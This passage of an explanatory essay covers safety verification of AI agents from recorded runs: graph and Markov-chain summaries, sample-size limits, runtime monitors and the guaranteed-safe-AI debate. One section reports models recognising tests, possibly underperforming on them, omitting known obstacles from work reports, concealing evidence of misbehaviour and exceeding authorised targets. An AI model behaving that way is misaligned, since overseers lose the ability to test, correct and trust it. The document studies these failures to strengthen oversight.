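Finally, a proof may not cover the deployed controller if the onboard computer rounds numbers differently from the calculations used in the proof. If the network's score for "climb" exceeds its score for "descend" by only a billionth, an aircraft's computer might choose to descend in a state where the proof covers only climbing. JuliaReach uses interval arithmetic for the equations of motion so that rounding in its own calculations doesn't hide a real behaviour, but this can't account for a different computer on board. An engineer can allow for that difference by widening the bounds on each score by the largest rounding error the onboard computer could make. Some cells will then permit both actions, and the proof has to hold for either one.

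## Summaries of agents built from observed runs, 2018 to 2026

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or searching the web, and reads the result. To prove a controller safe, engineers need equations for its surroundings, but nobody can write them for such an agent, because it can type any command and the result may depend on websites, files and other people. Researchers therefore record agents' runs and build a graph from the recordings. They first developed this approach to explain simpler learned policies.

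### Graphs of trained policies

In 2018, Koul and colleagues extracted small state machines from neural networks with memory. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), they compressed each network's observations and memory into a limited set of codes. The machines could show that a policy ran in cycles, but the codes were hard to interpret.

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, built graphs from features that people can read, each of them a yes-or-no fact about the situation. Their *abstract policy graph* groups situations that a policy treats alike. The program needs a set of recorded steps and an estimate of the reward the policy can still expect from each situation. It works as follows:

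1. Discard any recorded step in which the current policy would act differently.
2. Put the remaining situations into one group per action.
3. Find the feature that makes the largest difference to expected reward within any group, and split that group in two on it.
4. Repeat until no feature makes a difference above a chosen threshold.
5. Count how often a step leads from each group to each other group, and turn the counts into probabilities.

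Topin and Veloso tested this on an agent that makes an item out of parts, which may themselves need parts. With 15 items there are 32,768 possible situations. Given a tenth of them, the program was right over 93 per cent of the time about which features mattered to a decision. In the largest test, with about a billion situations, the graph was small because its size grew more slowly than the number of items. Its predictions of the agent's later actions were reliable when the result of every action was certain. When chance was involved, predictions further ahead were gradually less accurate.

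The rule for splitting groups has a weakness that matters for safety. Let v₁ and v₀ be the average expected rewards with and without a feature, and p₁ and p₀ the shares of situations with and without it. The size of the difference is

|v₁ − v₀| × √(p₁p₀),

and the threshold in these tests was 1. Suppose a missing safety guard lowers the expected reward by 5. If the guard is missing in half of a group's situations, the formula gives 2.5 and the program splits the group. If it is missing in 1 per cent of them, the formula gives about 0.5, and the dangerous situations stay merged with the ordinary ones.

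Later work made such graphs easier to read. With the graphs from *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022), users interpreted a policy correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the next best method. CAPS highlights the most important groups and describes each in a sentence (*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Ben-Porat and Amir turn recorded runs into text and have a language model write a prose summary of the agent's strategy. These methods help people understand what a summary contains, but a reader who understands a graph perfectly may still not know that it omits a failure.

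### From an agent's log to a graph

The first step in summarizing a language-model agent is to choose which features of the log to compare. *Back to the Definition* (2026) points out that language models often phrase the same content in slightly different ways. A program that compared exact wording would therefore treat nearly every step as a new state.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that automates the whole procedure. It describes each step by features such as the type of tool and any error code, then clusters similar steps, choosing the number of clusters that gives the cleanest separation. Next it counts transitions. If state j followed state i on cᵢⱼ occasions, out of cᵢ departures from i, the estimated probability is

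(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (cᵢ + m + 2),

where m is the number of clusters and the 2 stands for the two possible endings, success and failure. Finally, each cluster gets a label from its most common features, such as "plan", "tool call" or "retry".

The result is a *Markov chain*, in which the next state depends only on the present one. Real agents may not work like this. An agent might behave differently on a second failed attempt than on the first. The program therefore compares the predicted and observed times to success, and tests whether also knowing the previous state would improve the predictions. In 15 artificial collections of runs where the previous state did matter, only the second check detected this, and it did so in all 15.

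TraceToChain also predicted, to within 5.3 percentage points, how often seven simulated agents would succeed within a given number of steps. Markov chains had generated those runs, so the test shows that the program can recover such a chain from noisy data, but not whether real agents resemble one.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses mostly recordings of real agents, from 12 public datasets that include software repair, web browsing and customer service. Each state in its graphs stands for the agent's latest kind of action. If an agent searches, edits, searches again and then runs the code, both searches become one state, and the graph contains a loop between "search" and "edit". The graphs had 7 to 43 states, and each took about a tenth of a second or less to build.

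Merging in this way over-approximates the recordings, for the same reason as in existential abstraction. Every recorded run is still a path in the graph, and so are new combinations of recorded steps. The graphs reproduced at least 99.7 per cent of the steps in runs the program had not been given. They rejected every random sequence of actions and at least 99.9 per cent of shuffled ones.

These graphs over-approximate only the recorded runs, which are a sample of what the agent can do. A graph may therefore lack a transition simply because it was never recorded, whereas QSIM leaves one out because a filter has shown that it contradicts the model.

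### What a sample can miss

Suppose an agent causes serious damage in 1 run out of 1,000. The probability that 1,000 independent runs contain no such failure is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

More than a third of the teams that ran this test would see a perfect record.

If an agent has no failures in n runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is approximately 3/n. An agent with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n runs without failure, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n.

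| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) built graphs, each from 20 runs of an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on vulnerable computers. On one computer, every path in the graph led to success, but 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent.

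A reported rate of zero also has to be read against the number of cases tested. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond an authorised target when a task was very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and the later GPT-6 Astra did so in 0 per cent. That is a large improvement on this test, but zero out of 100 cases would still be consistent with a true rate of 3 per cent, and zero out of 1,000 with a rate of 0.3 per cent.

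These figures assume independent runs. A thousand runs might consist of ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. If the failure depends entirely on the task, the ten attempts at one task count as one observation, and the upper bound goes back up to 3 per cent.

Cho and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed to see every transition. If there are r transitions, each of which appears in at least a share p of runs, then

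N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

runs are enough to keep the chance of missing any of them below δ. Their graph for SWE-agent, which repairs software, has 51 transitions. With p at 1 per cent and δ at 5 per cent, the formula requires 693 runs. For transitions that appear in 1 run out of 1,000, it requires nearly 7,000. The user has to choose p in advance, and the formula promises nothing about rarer transitions.

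### Observed failures that disappear

Even when the recordings include a failure, the graph can omit the transition that led to it. To remove one-off digressions, Cho and colleagues' program deletes any transition that occurs only once in all the recordings, unless it is the only transition recorded from that state. If a coding agent deletes a database once in 5,000 recorded runs, the state "delete database" stays in the graph, but no arrow leads to it.

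This deletion also makes the formula for the number of runs less reliable, because the formula counts a transition as found once it has appeared. A transition that occurs in 1 per cent of runs is about seven times as likely to appear in exactly one of 693 runs as in none, so the program is more likely to omit it because it was deleted than because it never appeared.

Coarse features can hide a failure even when no data is dropped. If the features include only the tool's name, deleting a temporary file and deleting customer records are the same state. Averaging causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent runs a command 1,000 times, and it destroys data the one time that backups are off. The merged state shows a 0.1 per cent chance of data loss every time the agent uses the command, although the recordings suggest that the danger arises when backups are off.

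Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used Alergia, a learning algorithm designed to avoid such mergers. It keeps two states with the same label separate if what follows them differs by more than chance would explain. With few recordings, though, even a large difference could be due to chance. In the standard form of the test, with the significance level set to 0.05, two states visited ten times each stay separate only if some next step is at least 86 percentage points more common after one than after the other. For example, a state that led to disaster eight times out of ten could be merged with one that never did.

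*TraceGraph* (Nian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pooled 7,329 runs by five language models on 427 tasks and grouped similar steps within each task. Human reviewers compared pairs of steps and judged 85 per cent of pairs from the same group to be similar, against 40 per cent of pairs from different groups, so the groups are meaningful but imperfect.

### Tests that the model recognises

The 3/n rule applies to the conditions in which the runs were recorded. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the recordings are a biased sample of its behaviour in use.

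Evidence is growing that models recognise tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's November system card, a safety report published with a new model, which says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of "evaluation awareness" than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz also suspects that the model did worse on some biology tests because it detected that they were tests. He is interpreting uneven scores, which could have other explanations.

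A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent fails in 1 per cent of ordinary uses but never when it recognises a test. If it never recognises one, 1,000 test runs are almost certain to reveal the problem. If it recognises 95 per cent of them, only about 50 runs sample its ordinary behaviour, and the chance of seeing no failure is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

A clean record then gives an upper bound of about 3/50, or 6 per cent, on the failure rate in ordinary use, where the tester would have calculated 0.3 per cent. If the agent recognises every test, more runs do not help. Testers cannot simply correct for this, because they do not know what share of tests the agent recognises. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra was already recognising tests without mentioning it.

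METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that a future model with far fewer visible problems might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had reasoned about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI had reported incidents that included attempts to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR thinks testers can't determine before release whether a model has learned to avoid detection unless they have deep access to the developer's internal systems.

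Recording real use avoids an artificial setting. OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, as it does internally, but it found this model harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The labels on recorded runs can also be wrong. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. If a program labels runs using the agent's own reports, it will label some failed runs as successes.

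### Keeping hazards in the graph

The most direct remedy is to define the hazards before merging states. In *ProbGuard*, Wang and Wei (2025) have experts write yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and specify which combinations are unsafe. Each state records which conditions hold, so a safe situation and an unsafe one never share a state, which existential abstraction also requires.

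Nian and colleagues instead formed their groups first and then marked as "traps" the ones that unsuccessful runs tended to visit. When people reviewed a sample of 50 traps, they judged 36 per cent to be exploration and 16 per cent to be productive work, so a low success rate is a poor substitute for a definition of danger. But definitions written in advance, like the labels in Mallory and colleagues' merged graphs, protect only against hazards that someone has thought of.

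A program can also make unusual steps less likely to be merged into common groups. Nian and colleagues do this by giving rare features more weight when they compare steps. Suppose two steps both read a file, and one also triggers an error that occurs in one step out of 1,000. If all features count equally, the steps share one feature out of two, so their similarity is 0.5. If half of all steps read a file, the usual logarithmic weighting lowers the similarity to about 0.09, and the steps will probably stay in separate groups.

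To account for missing transitions, Wang and Wei add one to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible, so a transition that never appeared still gets a positive probability. This probability is a poor estimate of how often the transition happens. In a state with 20 recorded departures and five possible successors, each unseen successor gets 1/25, or 4 per cent, whether it really happens every tenth time or once in a million. The experts' list matters more, because a transition that they wrongly call impossible gets a probability of zero, which removes a real behaviour from the model. TraceToChain adds one to every count without consulting experts, so its graph includes every transition between its clusters but no longer rules any out.

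A compromise is to reserve an "unknown" state for steps that resemble none of the groups, and to draw arrows from it to every other state, including the hazards. This avoids making claims about situations that nobody has examined. The graph can't prove an agent safe, because a hazard is reachable from any state that might lead to "unknown". It can support the narrower claim that the agent avoids the hazard as long as it stays in known states and follows recorded transitions, but someone has to check that each run does so.

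### Checking a run as it happens

Cho and colleagues' program can check a run against the graph in about a hundredth of a millisecond. They also tested whether departures from the graph predict failure, measured as the chance that a failed run is ranked as riskier than a successful one. Departures from the graph scored 0.5, the same as guessing. Failed runs mostly follow the same arrows as successful ones. For example, an agent that keeps editing the wrong file stays in the loop between "search" and "edit".

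The score rose to as much as 0.94 when the program used other information from the graph: how often a run visited each state, how long its messages were and how unlikely its transitions were. It was 0.89 on ATBench, the one dataset with safety labels. These results come from complete runs. A simpler monitor for SWE-agent raised its alarm about a third of the way through a run, on average. It caught 95 per cent of the failures, and 86 per cent of its alarms were correct. But 84 per cent of all the runs failed, so flagging every run would have worked about as well.

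The graphs are particularly weak at detecting skipped steps. When Cho and colleagues deleted one step from a recorded sequence, the graphs rejected between 61 and 98 per cent of the altered sequences, depending on the dataset. In customer service, the missing step could be the identity check before a refund.

The graphs may also be of little help in judging which model is safer. In customer service tests, one graph fitted the runs of four different language models perfectly. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape the graph more than the model does. If so, two models could have the same graph even if one misuses its tools far more often.

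Wang and Wei's monitor calculates the probability that a run will stay safe and intervenes when that probability falls too low. They tested it on a household agent in simulated homes. When the monitor warned the agent, unsafe behaviour fell by 65 per cent, and the agent still completed 80 per cent as many tasks as before. Halting the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent but left more tasks unfinished.

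In seven simulated driving scenarios, the monitor gave a warning before every violation. At the setting that produced no false alarms, the warning came between 0.01 and 16 seconds ahead, and 0.01 seconds is too short to be useful. Wang and Wei also worked out how many recordings would guarantee that the calculated probabilities are close to the true ones. They used far fewer than that, 30 per scenario, to test whether the monitor was useful with realistic amounts of data.

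A monitor can offer a firmer guarantee if it checks a written rule. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the probability that an agent breaks the rule when some of the checks are unreliable. Suppose an email can leak personal data only if two filters both miss it, and each filter misses 1 per cent of cases. If their errors were independent, both would fail in 1 case in 10,000. If they fail on the same emails, the rate could be 1 in 100. The method makes no assumption about how the errors are related, so its limit would be the higher figure. That limit is correct only if the 1 per cent figure is correct, and engineers usually have to estimate that figure from a sample.

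### Language models as modellers

Choosing the features and categories takes expert time, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used a language model instead. The model reads all the recorded runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the results. It then merges categories that mean the same thing and assigns every step to a category. For example, it might label the output of a command that lists a user's permissions as "exploitable". The Alergia algorithm then derives the states and transitions.

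Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested whether the graphs contained useful knowledge by using them to advise a smaller language model on how to break into the same 12 computers. The model succeeded in 3 of 60 attempts without advice, 17 with the best of four ways of giving advice, and 1 with the worst. A graph scores well if it records the common routes to success. The score hardly changes if one of the graph's categories hides a rare failure, so the test is weak evidence about whether the graph covers rare behaviours.

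Mistakes in the categories can damage coverage. If the language model puts a harmless result and a dangerous one in the same category, the graph has no separate state for the dangerous result, and later processing cannot recover the distinction. Assigning a single step to the wrong category adds a path that never happened to the graph and may also remove a real one.

A language model could also write the constraints of a QDE, where mistakes that remove real behaviours are more dangerous than mistakes that add impossible ones. Leaving out a true constraint is fairly safe. If the language model omits the fact that a full tank drains faster than the tap can fill it, the simulation includes an overflow that can't happen, and an engineer investigates a false alarm. Adding that constraint when it is false removes a real overflow, and the simulator then validly deduces from the false constraint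 that the tank is safe. Leaving out a way for water to enter the tank is just as dangerous, because the closed-world assumption rules out any inflow that isn't listed.

A consistency check won't catch these dangerous mistakes, since a false constraint can be consistent with the others. Comparing the model with recorded runs, as in diagnosis, may catch them, but only if the runs include the behaviour missing from the model, so the comparison can miss a rare overflow that the model also omits.

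### The dispute over proofs for general agents

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that powerful AI systems should have to meet standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure. Above some level of risk, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in safety. The proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification within that model. Dalrymple and colleagues think this is feasible and that such systems could compete with AI without guarantees.

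Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model or specification for a general agent, even if the model doesn't have to be exact. Qualitative simulation shows that a very vague model can support a proof, as long as it leaves out nothing that can really happen. The difficulty is in modelling people. If an agent sends emails, a model that allows for every possible reaction includes some in which the reader does something terrible, so no email can be proved safe. To prove that an email is safe, the modeller has to exclude some reactions, and the proof then rests on an assumption about people that may be false.

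The specification is similarly difficult to write, because a goal like "the agent does not mislead the customer" is hard to state mathematically, unlike "the aircraft stay at least 500 feet apart". If a specification covers only the measurable part of a goal, an agent can satisfy it and still cause harm in ways it doesn't cover.

Both objections are weaker for narrower tasks. If an AI only proposes settings for a chemical plant, engineers may have a good model of the plant and an agreed list of dangerous states, and a program can check the settings before anyone uses them. The approach is therefore plausible for systems whose effects stay within a well-understood domain. For an agent with open access to the internet, the critics currently have the better argument, because nobody has produced a world model that is broad enough to be true but still narrow enough to prove anything useful.

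Proofs may become much easier to produce. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected language models to bring formal verification into ordinary software development. A language model's errors do little harm in this work, because a small, reliable program checks every proof and rejects the invalid ones.

Easier proofs would remove one obstacle to the proposal but do little to settle the dispute about world models and specifications. An ordinary program's source code already describes precisely what the program does, and "never crashes with a memory error" is a short specification. An agent's behaviour depends on a neural network and on everything the agent encounters, and neither has a comparable description.

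Verified software can still make an agent safer if it limits what the agent can do. For example, every payment might have to go through a program proven to refuse transfers above a fixed limit. Like a proof from Forbus's graph of possible actions, this proof holds whatever the agent decides. But it covers only payments made through that program, so it doesn't apply if the agent persuades an employee to transfer the money another way.
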